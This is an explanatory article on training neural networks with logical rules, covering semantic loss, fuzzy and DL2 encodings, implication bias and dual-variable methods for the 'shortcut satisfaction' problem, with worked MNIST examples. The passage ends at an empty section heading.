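# Learning with logical constraints and the problem of shortcut satisfaction

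## How a logical rule becomes part of training

Learning with logical constraints is a family of machine-learning methods that train a neural network on rules as well as examples. A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Ordinary training runs it on inputs with known answers, computes a loss (a number that grows with the network's errors) and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent, and it can also train the network on a rule. Someone who knows that a predicted route must be connected, or that no digit is both a 3 and an 8, writes this as a logical formula over the network's outputs and turns the formula into a second loss. Gradient descent then lowers both losses together. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (2022) calls methods of this kind loss-based, as opposed to those that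 build the rule into the network's structure. Loss-based methods are easy to add to an existing network, but the network can lower a rule's loss without learning what the rule's author intended. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls this failure shortcut satisfaction.

### One rule and its vocabulary

Li and colleagues give an example using MNIST, a standard collection of labelled images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. They deleted the label from every training image of a 6 and instead supplied the rule that if an image turned by 180 degrees is a 9, the image is a 6. If P stands for "the turned image is a 9" and Q for "the image is a 6", the rule is P → Q. The same network evaluates both statements, processing each image once as given and once turned.

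A literal is a basic statement or its negation, so "the image is a 6" and "the turned image is not a 9" are both literals. In classical logic an implication fails in only one case, when its condition holds and its conclusion does not. "If P then Q" therefore means the same as "not P or Q", and most of the methods below work on that form. A choice of true or false for each basic statement is an assignment. Of the four assignments to P and Q, three satisfy the rule:

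- P and Q both true, as for an ordinary 6;
- P and Q both false, as for a 3, which is not a 6 and does not turn into a 9;
- P false and Q true, as for a 6 so oddly written that it does not pass for a 9 when turned.

Only P true with Q false breaks the rule. Which satisfying assignment is the right one depends on the image.

Longer rules are usually written in conjunctive normal form (CNF), a list of clauses joined by "and", where each clause is a list of literals joined by "or". "Not P or Q" is already in this form, with a single clause. The reverse rule, that a 6 turned over is a 9, adds the clause "not Q or P". Requiring an image to show exactly one of ten digits takes 46 clauses: one that lists all ten digits as alternatives, and 45 like "not a 3 or not an 8" that each rule out one pair.

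### Rules in place of labels

With the labels for 6 removed, the ordinary loss never rewards the answer "6". The images of sixes remain in the training data, and the network can still learn what a 9 looks like from the labelled nines. The rule is meant to apply that knowledge to the sixes, which look like nines when turned upside down.

*Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives a similar example with furniture. A network is 90% confident that one object in a picture is a chair and 95% confident that a second object is part of it, but only 50% confident that the second object is a cushion and 10% confident that it is an armrest. If a rule states that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest, the natural correction is to raise the network's confidence in "cushion", even though nobody has labelled the picture.

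How much this helps depends on how many labels are missing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, trained a small network on MNIST with only 100 labelled images and added the rule that every image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. When all the images were labelled, the rule made no appreciable difference, because a network that fits its labels already satisfies it. Most of the gain with 100 labels didn't require logic either, since a simpler penalty on undecided predictions reached 96.3%. But that penalty has no obvious extension to more complicated rules, and Xu and colleagues base their argument for logic on those rules.

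Rules can occasionally replace labels almost entirely. In *DL2*, Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019) trained a network to predict shortest distances in a graph using only rules, such as that the starting point is at distance 0 and that the distances of neighbouring points differ by at most 1. Its mean squared error was 0.103, compared with 0.090 for a network trained on the true distances and 0.668 for always guessing 1. But those rules come close to defining shortest distance, whereas the rule about sixes leaves three assignments open for every image.

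### From formula to number

Gradient descent needs a quantity that changes gradually with the network's parameters, but a logical rule is either true or false. *Logic of Differentiable Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) describes the general solution, a differentiable logic, which consists of a language for writing rules and a way to translate every expression in that language into a loss. The translations in use differ in what they substitute for the values true and false.

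Suppose that, partway through training, the network receives an unlabelled 6. It gives P a probability of 0.7, because the turned image closely resembles the nines it has learned to recognise, and Q a probability of 0.01, because nothing in its training has led it to answer "6".

**Semantic loss** is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds. Xu and colleagues obtain this probability by treating the network's outputs as independent coin tosses. For a rule α over statements with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

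L(α, p) = −log Σ Π pᵢ Π (1 − pⱼ),

where the sum runs over all satisfying assignments, i over the statements true in the assignment, and j over those false in it. In the example the three satisfying assignments have these probabilities:

- both true: 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007
- both false: 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.297
- P false, Q true: 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003

They add up to 0.307, and the loss is −ln 0.307 = 1.18. A label such as "the image is a 6" can be treated as the simplest kind of rule, a single literal. The formula then reduces to −log p, the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers use.

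The sum can be long. Xu and colleagues shorten it by compiling the rule into a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, then replacing the gates with multiplication and addition. Evaluating the circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some rules compiling it is hard. Li and colleagues found semantic loss intractable on three of their four tasks.

**Fuzzy operators** come from fuzzy logic, where a statement can have any degree of truth between 0 and 1. The network's probabilities serve as these degrees. Negation turns a into 1 − a, and each connective has a formula for combining degrees. Van Krieken and colleagues describe the common families. For "a and b", the product family uses ab, the Gödel family min(a, b), and the Łukasiewicz family max(a + b − 1, 0). For "a or b", they use a + b − ab, max(a, b) and min(a + b, 1), respectively. Training then increases the rule's degree of truth,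 for example by minimizing one minus that degree.

**DL2**, the system of Fischer and colleagues, starts from comparisons between numbers instead of degrees of truth. The loss of "t ≤ t′" is max(t − t′, 0), the amount by which the comparison fails. "And" adds losses, "or" multiplies them, and negation moves inwards until it reaches a comparison, which it reverses. DL2 has no separate treatment of implication and, as *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023) notes, rewrites it as "not P or Q". A rule's loss is zero exactly when the rule holds. In the example, one can write "not P" as "the probability of P equals 0" and "Q" as "the probability of Q equals 1". Their losses are 0.7 and 0.99, which multiply to 0.693. A laxer encoding, which accepts a probability of at most 0.05 for P or at least 0.95 for Q, gives 0.65 × 0.94 = 0.611.

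| Translation of "not P or Q" | Formula (p for P, q for Q) | Probability or truth | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | −ln(1 − p + pq) | 0.307 | 1.18 |
| Product | 1 − p + pq | 0.307 | 0.693 |
| Gödel | max(1 − p, q) | 0.300 | 0.700 |
| Łukasiewicz | min(1 − p + q, 1) | 0.310 | 0.690 |
| DL2 | p(1 − q) | none | 0.693 |

The translations hardly differ on a rule this short, and the product operator even returns the exact probability. Their results diverge once a statement occurs more than once in a rule. For example, the two-way rule "P if and only if Q" can be written as "(not P or Q) and (not Q or P)" or as "(P and Q) or (not P and not Q)", which are logically equivalent. Semantic loss uses a probability of 0.304 for both wordings, because it depends only on which assignments satisfy the rule. The product operators give 0.306 for the first wording and 0.302 for the second.

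The gap is small here, but how a fuzzy rule is written can determine whether a network learns anything from it. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy encodings of the exactly-one-digit rule. The first was 1 whatever the network predicted, and the second stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave them a useful training signal.

Flat regions also hinder training. Under the Łukasiewicz "and", two statements with truth 0.2 each have a joint truth of max(0.2 + 0.2 − 1, 0) = 0, and small changes to either leave it at 0, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Fischer and colleagues use this case to argue for DL2, whose loss at the same point is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 and falls as either statement becomes truer. However, Li and colleagues point out that DL2 distorts the size of the loss when it multiplies the losses of alternatives. For example, two alternatives that each fail by 0.1 have a joint loss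 of only 0.01.

Fuzzy logic also offers implications that are not defined as "not P or Q". Van Krieken and colleagues describe R-implications, under which a rule is fully true whenever P is no truer than Q. In the example P is much truer than Q, and the Gödel version gives the rule a truth of 0.01, where max(1 − p, q) gave 0.3. The product version gives q/p, about 0.014, while the Łukasiewicz value stays at 0.31. So the choice of implication can matter more than the choice of family.

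### Joining the rule to the ordinary loss

The simplest way to combine the two losses is a weighted sum. Xu and colleagues minimise the existing loss plus w times the semantic loss, with w chosen in advance. Li and colleagues set w to 0.5 when they ran semantic loss on the rule about sixes, so the image in the example would add 0.5 × 1.18 = 0.59 to the total. Fischer and colleagues use a similar sum in their experiment with scarce labels, where labelled images contribute the ordinary loss and unlabelled images contribute the weighted loss of the rule.

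A good fixed weight is hard to choose before training because how much the two losses conflict can depend on the dataset. In one test, Fischer and colleagues imposed a rule that limits how fast a classifier's outputs may change near the training images. On MNIST, the share of cases that obeyed the rule rose from 0% to 100%, and accuracy fell only from 99.62% to 99.56%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the share rose from 0% to 98.6%, but accuracy fell from 92.8% to 81.1%.

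Primal-dual training learns the weight instead. In *A Primal Dual Formulation For Deep Learning With Constraints*, Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues (2019) formulate the task as minimising the ordinary loss subject to the rules. Their example network labels words both by part of speech and by the kind of thing they name, and the label "organization" may go only with a noun or a preposition. They convert such a rule into a soft logical constraint on the network's output probabilities, which lets them measure how badly the network violates it.

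The standard way to solve a problem of this form is to give each rule a multiplier λ and alternate two steps. The primal step adjusts the network to lower the ordinary loss plus λ times the violation. The dual step raises λ in proportion to the remaining violation. With a violation of 0.693 and a dual step size of 0.1, λ grows from 0 to about 0.07 after one update and about 0.7 after ten, if the violation stays the same. Once the rule holds, λ stops growing. The user still has to choose a step size, but the weight of a rule that stays violated increases automatically. Because λ multiplies the violation of the whole rule, it does not distinguish satisfying the rule through "not P" from satisfying it through Q.

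### The satisfaction rate

Researchers measure the result with a satisfaction rate, the share of test inputs on which the rule holds. Fischer and colleagues call it constraint accuracy and report it alongside ordinary accuracy. The two can differ widely. Xu and colleagues trained a network to mark the shortest path on a small grid, under the rule that its output must form a valid path between two given points. Semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, but the share of entirely correct paths rose only from 5.6% to 28.5%, so more than half of the valid paths were wrong.

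The rate also depends on a tolerance. A classifier's probabilities come close to 0 and 1 without reaching them, so a rule that requires exactly 1 would fail on nearly every input. Li and colleagues therefore relax each comparison by a set threshold. They use 0.01 in their classification tasks and 1 in a task where the network predicts distances in a graph whose edges have lengths from 1 to 9. Satisfaction rates from papers with different tolerances are not directly comparable. A high rate on "not P or Q" is also no evidence that the network has learned to recognise a 6, because an "or" holds whenever one of its parts does.

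### Neurosymbolic predictors

In the methods described so far, the network gives the final answer and the rule acts only during training. In a neurosymbolic predictor, the network perceives objects and a symbolic computation makes the decisions, as *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) describes. The standard exercise is to learn digits from their sums. Each training example consists of two unlabelled images of digits and their total, say 3. For each image, the network assigns probabilities to the ten possible concepts, here the digits 0 to 9, and the rules of addition turn these into probabilities for the nineteen possible totals. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) gives the general form. Each possible answer has a logical formula, exactly one formula is true in any given case, and the probability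 of each answer is a sum over the assignments that satisfy its formula. For a total of 3, the satisfying pairs are 0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, and 3 and 0. The predictor adds up their four probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the result, the same calculation as in semantic loss. The total is the only information about which pairs to consider, so training can lower the loss by making any of the four more probable.

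## Vacuous satisfaction and why gradient descent favours it

A network can satisfy "if P then Q" by making P false, without learning anything about Q. Logicians call a rule vacuously true when it holds because P is false, and this is usually the correct outcome. About nine in ten MNIST images are not sixes, and P really is false on nearly all of them, but it is true on an ordinary 6.

A definition of the failure must therefore compare the network's value of P with the true one. Vacuous satisfaction occurs on an input when the rule holds only because the network makes P false, although P is true of that input. Li and colleagues observed an extreme form, in which existing methods pushed P towards false on every image, including images of sixes.

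The overall satisfaction rate does not distinguish a network that has learned the rule from one that satisfies it vacuously. Suppose that a tenth of the test images are sixes and that all of them look like nines when turned. A perfect network satisfies the rule on every image, and so does a network that never recognises a 9 in a turned image. Reporting each literal separately helps a little, since "not P" holds on 90% of the images for the perfect network and on 100% for the other. Counting only the sixes separates the two much more clearly, because there "not P" should never hold and Q always should. Li and colleagues report their results this way. Their network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule on 97.0% of test sixes, but "not P" also held on 97.0% of them and Q held on none. This method can expose vacuous satisfaction only when the test data are labelled, since it requires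 knowing which images are sixes.

Shortcuts can also satisfy rules that have no condition. Li and colleagues trained a network to predict shortest distances in a graph under the rules that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and that it never exceeds the length of a detour through C (the triangle inequality). Predicting 0 for every pair of points satisfies both. For CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes and 20 superclasses, they required the probability of each superclass to be either 0 or 1. A network obeys this rule even if it assigns a probability of 1 to fish for a photograph of a girl. These shortcuts involve no false condition, so checking a condition would not reveal them. In both tasks, an ordinary loss on the labelled examples penalises such errors, but it gives no such protection for a class without labels.

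### One step of training on an unlabelled six

Take the unlabelled 6 from the earlier example, to which the network gives P a probability of p = 0.7 and Q a probability of q = 0.01. Semantic loss is −ln(1 − p + pq), and its derivatives are

∂L/∂p = (1 − q) / (1 − p + pq) = 0.99 / 0.307 ≈ 3.2

∂L/∂q = −p / (1 − p + pq) = −0.7 / 0.307 ≈ −2.3.

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the loss pushes P down with a strength of 3.2 and Q up with a strength of 2.3. Training changes these probabilities indirectly, through the scores that the network computes for each digit. Softmax converts the ten scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A small change in a score changes its own probability by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for P and 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 for Q. Multiplying each push by its factor gives a push of about 0.68 down on the score for P and 0.02 up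 on the score for Q, a ratio of thirty to one, so the score for Q's class, which never had a label, barely changes.

In general, the push on P divided by the push on Q is (1 − p)/q, which here is 0.3/0.01 = 30. The push on Q is larger only if q exceeds 1 − p. When q is 0.01, that requires the network to be more than 99% sure that the turned image is a 9.

The satisfying assignments give the same result. Their total probability is 0.307, and "both false" accounts for 97% of it. The derivative of semantic loss with respect to a statement's score is the statement's current probability minus its probability given that the rule holds. For P this is 0.7 − 0.007/0.307, which is again 0.68. Li and colleagues object that semantic loss does not discriminate between satisfying assignments. More precisely, it favours each one in proportion to the probability the network already gives it, and that probability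 is tiny for assignments in which a class without labels is true.

Suppose training has lowered P to 0.1, with Q still at 0.01. The rule holds with probability 0.901, and the pushes on the probabilities are 1.1 downward for P and 0.11 upward for Q. On the scores they are about 0.099 and 0.0011, a ratio of ninety to one. The push on Q's score is a twentieth of what it was, because P has fallen to a seventh of its earlier value and the push is divided by the probability that the rule holds, which has nearly tripled. Every step that lowers P also weakens the only push that could teach the network to answer "6". If the two scores moved independently and only the rule acted on them, Q would have risen from 0.010 to just 0.011 by the time P reached 0.001.

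Cross-entropy on the labelled images lowers the score of every wrong digit. None of these images is a 6, so training on them lowers the score for "6", which helps to keep Q small. The labelled nines increase P by raising the score for "9" on images that resemble a turned 6. They can keep P high only to the extent that the network fails to distinguish nines from turned 6s.

The product operator has the same problem. Its truth value for the rule is also 1 − p + pq, so any loss computed from that value gives the ratio (1 − p)/q. Van Krieken and colleagues noticed the similarity and suspected that semantic loss shares many of the practical problems they had found in product operators.

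### Four ways to correct a broken rule

Their analysis uses the rule "all ravens are black". Suppose that a network reports a raven that is not black. There are four possible responses:

- trust "raven" and correct the colour, so that the object is a black raven (modus ponens);
- trust the colour and conclude that the object is not a raven (modus tollens);
- distrust both, which gives a black object that is not a raven;
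- accept the report as an exception.

Van Krieken and colleagues see little use in distrusting both. An exception may be real, but the network's output doesn't show when. Van Krieken opens his thesis with a fable in which a network sees a white raven and its dissatisfied supervisors tell the bird that it is not a raven.

That leaves the first two responses, of which withdrawing "raven" is more likely to be right. The world contains far more non-black things that are not ravens than it contains ravens, so when the network labels something a non-black raven, it has most likely misclassified some other object. Van Krieken and colleagues compare this to class imbalance, the difficulty of learning a rare class from data dominated by common ones.

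They also connect it with the raven paradox, which the philosopher Carl Hempel described in 1945. If an example of a general statement is evidence for it, and logically equivalent statements are supported by the same evidence, then a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black, because it is an example of "everything that is not black is not a raven". Fuzzy losses have a similar property. Changing a report of a white raven to a black raven raises the rule's truth value exactly as much as changing it to a green apple. A network that has reported a thousand black ravens and one white one gets the same score as a network that has reported a thousand green apples and one white raven, although only the first has shown that it can recognise ravens.

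Common inputs also dominate the gradient. With the product operator, the gradient pushes p down with strength 1 − q and pushes q up with strength p. On an image where both probabilities are close to 0, the push on p is therefore close to 1 and the push on q is close to 0. If most images are like this, most of the gradient goes into lowering a probability that is already close to 0.

Van Krieken and colleagues propose two ways to reduce this effect. The first adds up the logarithms of the rule's truth values over all inputs, which divides each push by the truth value. The push against P becomes 3.2 for the unlabelled 6, as in semantic loss, but it remains 1 in the corner. The second is a new family of operators, the sigmoidal implications, which pass the truth value I of an existing implication through an S-shaped curve:

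σ_I = [(1 + e^(s/2)) · σ(sI − s/2) − 1] / (e^(s/2) − 1), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A larger s makes the curve steeper in the middle and flatter at the ends. When s = 9 and I is the product implication, the gradient pushing P down in the corner falls from 1 to 0.1, while the gradient on the unlabelled 6 rises from 0.99 to 1.16.

Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, tested the operators on MNIST, using labels for 1% of the images. The network learned to recognise digits and to judge whether two images show the same digit. Rules connected the two tasks. If both images are zeros, they show the same digit, and if one is a zero and they show the same digit, the other is a zero too. The other digits had equivalent rules, and a last rule made "same" symmetric. The remaining images also had labels, which training ignored, so the researchers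 could check how much of the gradient on Q fell on cases where Q was true. Training on the labels alone gave 95.0% accuracy.

| Implication | Push against P | Push for Q | Share of push on Q | Correct share of push on Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, 1 − p + pq | 1 − q | p | 8% | 85% | 96.9% |
| Gödel, max(1 − p, q) | 1 if 1 − p > q | 1 if q > 1 − p | 10% | 88% | 96.1% |
| Łukasiewicz, min(1 − p + q, 1) | 1 if p > q | 1 if p > q | 50% | 3% | 97.0% |
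| Gödel R-implication | 0 | 1 if p > q | 100% | 7% | 90.6% |
| Product R-implication | q/p² if p > q | 1/p if p > q | 86% | 1% | 94.0% |

The sigmoidal version of the product implication did best, with 97.3% at s = 9, but its advantage seems to depend on the training algorithm. In their longer study of fuzzy operators, van Krieken and colleagues measured 96.3% for both the plain and sigmoidal versions with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, and 97.3% for the sigmoidal version with basic gradient descent. They also acknowledge that Ladder Networks, which use no rules, had already reached 98.9% with only 100 labelled images.

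In the two product-based and Gödel "or" forms, around nine tenths of the push went against the condition, but accuracy still rose. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that much of the useful learning came from modus tollens and that future work should embrace it. This seems to contradict the example of the sixes, where the push against P ruins the result.

The explanation is how often the condition is true. Two random MNIST images are both zeros about once in a hundred times, so a push against "both are zeros" is right 99% of the time, even if the network has learned nothing. In the experiment, 97% to 99% of the push against P was correct, but in the longer study van Krieken and colleagues set 99% as the level above which they would be confident that the pushes beat random guessing. Among the unlabelled sixes, the condition is nearly always true, so the same push is nearly always wrong. Modus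 tollens is a good default when the condition is rare, but it fails on exactly the inputs that a rule like the one about sixes is meant to teach the network about.

### Implication bias

He, Dai and Li (2022), in *Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, treat the persistent push to lower P's truth value as a defect and define it formally. Let I(x, y) be the truth value of the implication when P has truth value x and Q has truth value y. A loss based on I is implication biased if there is a small δ > 0 such that, for every x between 0 and δ, some y makes ∂I/∂x negative. In other words, even when P is already almost false, making it less true can still raise the truth value of the implication.

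He and colleagues prove that the loss is implication biased if, for some fixed y below δ, I(x, y) decreases steadily as x grows. The proof is immediate because the same y works for every x. They find that the product, Gödel and Łukasiewicz forms of "not P or Q" are all biased. The sigmoidal implications are biased too, because the S-shaped curve changes the size of the slope but not its sign.

The theorem is broad because the definition requires only that a push exists, however weak or harmless. Such a push is hard to avoid because an implication must be fully true when P and Q are both false and fully false when P is true and Q is false, so its value must fall somewhere in between. The Gödel R-implication, which had the lowest accuracy in the table above, escapes the bias because it never pushes on P, but it jumps at p = q, and He and colleagues consider only differentiable implications.

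He and colleagues illustrated the harm in a small experiment with four clusters of points, each with its own colour and shape, so that all circles were blue and everything blue was a circle. They supplied labels for shape only, plus one rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". The initial model predicted the colours correctly. After training with the product implication, it no longer predicted blue for any point, and in one of the two cases it also got shapes wrong, despite having labels for them. He and colleagues attribute this to the many points that are neither blue nor circles. Each has a small loss, but together they contribute enough gradient to suppress the rule's condition.

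### Giving less weight to irrelevant inputs

Their remedy, the reduced implication-bias logic loss (RILL), assumes that an input with a low rule loss has little to teach about the rule. It comes in three versions:

- the threshold version averages only the losses of at least ε and ignores the rest;
- the squared version averages the squares of the losses;
- the combined version squares the losses below ε and leaves the others as they are.

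Squaring the loss ℓ multiplies its derivative by 2ℓ. The effect is clear when the unlabelled 6 is compared with an image of a 3 for which p = 0.02 and q = 0.01. The loss used by He and colleagues, 1 − log₂(1 + I), is about 0.61 for the 6 and 0.014 for the 3. Although the loss of the 3 is more than forty times smaller, its push against P is 0.72, two thirds of the 1.09 from the 6. Squaring reduces the push from the 3 to 0.02 and raises the push from the 6 to 1.34. A threshold of, for example, ε = 0.02 would remove the 3 altogether, because its loss is below that.

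He and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. In the first, images from CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, stood for digits and formed equations such as 1 + 5 = 06. A hundred rules described the sums, such as "if the first digit is 5 and the second is 2, the third is 0 and the fourth is 7". In the second task, the rules linked the classes of CIFAR-100 to their superclasses, as in "if shark, then fish". The table gives classification accuracy, with the number of labelled images per class in the column headings.

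| Loss | Addition, 8 labels | Addition, 1 label | CIFAR-100, 10 labels | CIFAR-100, 1 label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | not given | not given | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Product implication | 18.9% | 19.0% | 44.5% | 22.9% |
| Semantic loss | 72.7% | 67.9% | 43.1% | 22.8% |
| RILL, threshold | 85.5% | 85.8% | 45.6% | 23.3% |
| RILL, squared | 85.0% | 85.8% | 45.4% | 23.6% |
| RILL, combined | 81.4% | 83.2% | 45.1% | 23.6% |

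On the addition task, the plain product loss does little better than guessing among ten classes, while RILL reaches about 86% accuracy with one labelled image per class. He and colleagues also found RILL more robust than the other losses when they removed up to 60 of the 100 rules. On CIFAR-100, however, the best version gains less than one percentage point over training without rules, and the two older losses do slightly worse than no rules. He and colleagues explain that a superclass rule does not identify the correct class within the superclass.

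The comparison has several limitations. He and colleagues gave the product loss and RILL the same weight in the addition task, 0.7, but chose the weight of semantic loss from six candidates, so part of the product loss's poor result may come from an unsuitable weight. To save computation, they also handled the rules separately in semantic loss and then combined them without removing every overlap. In their discussion they rank the squared version last, although in their figures for the addition task it nearly ties for first place and the combined version is the weakest. Most importantly, they measured accuracy and not how often each part of a rule held, so the results are consistent with the explanation that RILL prevents vacuous satisfaction but do not test it directly.

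Van Krieken and colleagues had earlier tried a method closely related to the squared version, combining the truth values of a rule through a root mean square error. This also removes the push in the corner where P and Q are both close to 0. The share of the push that went to Q rose from 14% to 46%, but the correct share of the push fell from 96% to 72% on P and from 53% to 42% on Q. Accuracy hardly changed, at 96.2% compared with 96.3%. They explained similar patterns in other experiments by arguing that updates in the corner tend to be correct, since the network is already confident there. The pushes that RILL would suppress were therefore mostly harmless in their task.

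RILL also leaves the ratio between the pushes on P and Q unchanged, because squaring, the threshold and the sigmoidal curve each multiply both pushes by the same factor. On the unlabelled 6, the push on P is still thirty times the push on Q, so the loss still favours denying the condition. These methods do stop thousands of threes and sevens from dragging P down, which gives a network whose "9" score stays high on turned sixes a better chance of passing the point where Q gets the larger push.

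Making the rule two-way does not remove the shortcut either. Logic programming has a standard procedure for this, Clark's completion, which turns "A if B" and "A if C" into "A exactly when B or C". He and colleagues tried it on the addition task and found that it did not help once rules were missing, because the completed rules were then false. For sixes and nines the two-way rule is nearly true, but "both false" still satisfies it. At p = 0.7 and q = 0.01, its semantic loss pushes P's score down with a strength of 0.68, the same as under the one-way rule, and pushes Q's score up with a strength of only 0.013.

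### When the condition itself is misread

Letting the rule act on Q alone removes the push against P, which can do damage, but it also prevents the loss from correcting P, which may be the mistake. Suppose an unlabelled, badly written 4 looks somewhat like a 9 when turned, so that the network again gives P a probability of 0.7 and Q a probability of 0.01. The right correction is to lower P, but a loss that can only raise Q trains the network to classify the 4 as a 6.

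The Gödel R-implication is a loss of this kind. It reached 90.6% accuracy, more than four points below training without any rules. Only 7% of its push on Q was correct, compared with 10% for random guessing. The Łukasiewicz implication applies the same push to Q but adds an equal push against P, and it reached 97.0%. Van Krieken and colleagues infer that the push against P is necessary.

They also trained the network with one group of rules at a time. Rules of the form "if both images are zeros, they show the same digit" mention particular digits only in their conditions, so they can never directly raise the network's confidence in a digit. Training with these rules alone gave 95.6%, compared with 95.2% for the rules with a digit in the conclusion. The difference is small, but it suggests that a network can learn something about digits just from information about what an image is not.

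The objection is therefore sound, but the evidence against removing the push on P is weaker than it looks. The Gödel R-implication pushes Q with full strength whenever p exceeds q, even at p = 0.1 and q = 0, where the network assigns both statements a low probability. The product R-implication is worse in this respect, because its push on Q is 1/p, which is 10 at the same point. Much of the push from both operators goes to raising conclusions whose conditions are probably false. A loss could instead keep the product operator's push on Q, which is proportional to p, and drop only the push on P. None of the five operators in the comparison does this, so their results do not rule it out. Such a loss would still mishandle the badly written 4.

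No formula that depends only on p and q can treat both images correctly. The 6 and the 4 have the same two probabilities, so they receive the same gradients with respect to p and q, but the 6 needs a higher Q and the 4 needs a lower P. Something other than p and q has to distinguish them. More labelled nines could make the network surer of P on real sixes than on stray fours. Other options are a further rule that excludes one of the assignments, or a weight on each literal that training adjusts, which is the approach Li and colleagues take with their dual variables.

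## Learning how a rule is satisfied with dual variables

To separate cases like the 6 and the badly written 4, Li and colleagues give every literal its own weight, called a dual variable, and train the weights together with the network. A large weight on "not P" or on Q marks that literal as the one that should make the rule true. Li and colleagues presented the method at ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference, and posted the paper online in March 2024.

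### The cost of a rule

Every basic statement becomes a comparison v ≤ c, where v is computed by the network and c is a constant. Its loss is S(v) = max(v − c, 0), as in DL2. For an "at least" statement, the subtraction is reversed, so the loss for "Q has a probability of at least 0.95" is max(0.95 − q, 0), where q is the network's probability for Q.

Li and colleagues do not list the constants they used for the rule about sixes. The simplest choice is p ≤ 0 for "not P" and q ≥ 1 for Q. The penalties for the two literals are then p and 1 − q, or 0.7 and 0.99 for the unlabelled 6 in the earlier example.

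An "or" holds when at least one of its parts has zero loss, and an "and" holds only when all of them do. The loss of an "or" could therefore be the minimum of its parts' losses, and the loss of an "and" the maximum, but the gradient would then reach only one part at a time. For an "or", all the training would go to whichever part was closest to holding at the start. *Artificial Neural Networks that Learn to Satisfy Logic Constraints* (2017) gives the example "A or B or not C or not D", where A, B, C and D have truth values of 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. "Not C" is the closest to holding, so the gradient lowers C and leaves the other three statements unchanged.

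Li and colleagues replace the minimum and maximum with weighted averages. For parts with costs S₁, …, Sₖ and weights τ₁, …, τₖ that are never negative and add up to 1,

"or": min over τ of Σ τᵢSᵢ

"and": max over τ of Σ τᵢSᵢ.

The weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the part with the smallest loss, and highest when it is all on the part with the largest. Fully optimised weights therefore give the plain minimum and maximum, and the new encoding differs from these only while the weights are still changing. The weights start out equal, so at first every part receives a share of the gradient.

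The "and" weights come from the same theory as the multiplier λ in primal-dual training. Training updates them to raise the cost, which shifts emphasis to the parts of the rule the network satisfies least. It updates the "or" weights to lower the cost, as it does the network's own parameters. Vacuous satisfaction happens inside an "or", so the "or" weights are the ones that matter for it.

For a longer rule in conjunctive normal form, each clause i gets an "and" weight μᵢ, and each literal j in it gets an "or" weight νᵢⱼ:

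S = max over μ, min over ν of Σᵢ Σⱼ μᵢ νᵢⱼ max(vᵢⱼ − cᵢⱼ, 0).

The two-way rule for sixes and nines has the clauses "not P or Q" and "not Q or P". On the unlabelled 6, "not P" has a loss of 0.7 and "Q" 0.99 in the first clause, while "not Q" has a loss of 0.01 and "P" 0.3 in the second. With equal weights, the clauses have losses of 0.845 and 0.155, and the whole rule has a loss of 0.5. The weights then shift toward "not P" in the first clause, toward "not Q" in the second, and toward the first clause over the second. If p and q stayed the same, the rule's loss would end at 0.7, the loss of "not P".

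### Where equal weights help

Li and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the rule "v² ≤ −1 or 3v ≥ 2", where v is a real number. No real number satisfies the first part, so the rule holds only if v is at least 2/3. The penalty is v² + 1 for the first part and max(2 − 3v, 0) for the second.

At v = 0 these costs are 1 and 2. The plain minimum selects the first, whose slope 2v is zero at this point, so gradient descent stops there. The selected cost belongs to the part that can never hold.

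With weights of one half, the loss is (v² + 1)/2 + max(2 − 3v, 0)/2. Its slope at v = 0 is −1.5, so v increases. The slope stays negative up to v = 2/3, where the second term reaches zero, and is positive after that. The loss is therefore lowest at v = 2/3, which satisfies the rule. Because the second term is now zero, the weight moves to it and the total loss falls to zero.

Li and colleagues give the solution as v = 1.5. This value also satisfies the rule, but it is the lowest point only if the second cost keeps falling below zero. Their formula has 2 − v where the rule requires 2 − 3v. With 2 − v the lowest point would be 0.5, which breaks the rule, so the 2 − v is presumably a misprint.

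The order of the steps matters more than the misprint. At v = 0, the impossible part has the lower loss, and the second part's loss becomes lower only once v passes about 0.30. If the weights reach their optimum before v moves, all the weight goes to the impossible part and v stays at 0, as it does under the plain minimum.

When v and the weights change gradually, the outcome depends on their relative speeds. With a step size of 0.1 for both, the weight on the impossible part rises from 0.5 to 0.67 and then falls, and v satisfies the rule after nine steps. If the weights move five times as fast, the impossible part has all the weight within three steps, and v slides back to 0. The example shows that the method can escape a dead end, but only if the weights move slowly enough.

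The paper's second example concerns DL2, which multiplies the losses of alternatives. For the rule "v = 1 or v = 2 or v = 3", Li and colleagues object that multiplication creates two bad points, at 1.5 and 2.5, where the slope is zero. The slope is actually zero near 1.42 and 2.58, and both points are peaks, so gradient descent moves away from them. Equal weights have their own problem here, because they pull v towards 2 from almost anywhere, even from 1.1, until the weights have shifted far enough towards the nearest alternative.

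### A loss with a learned variance

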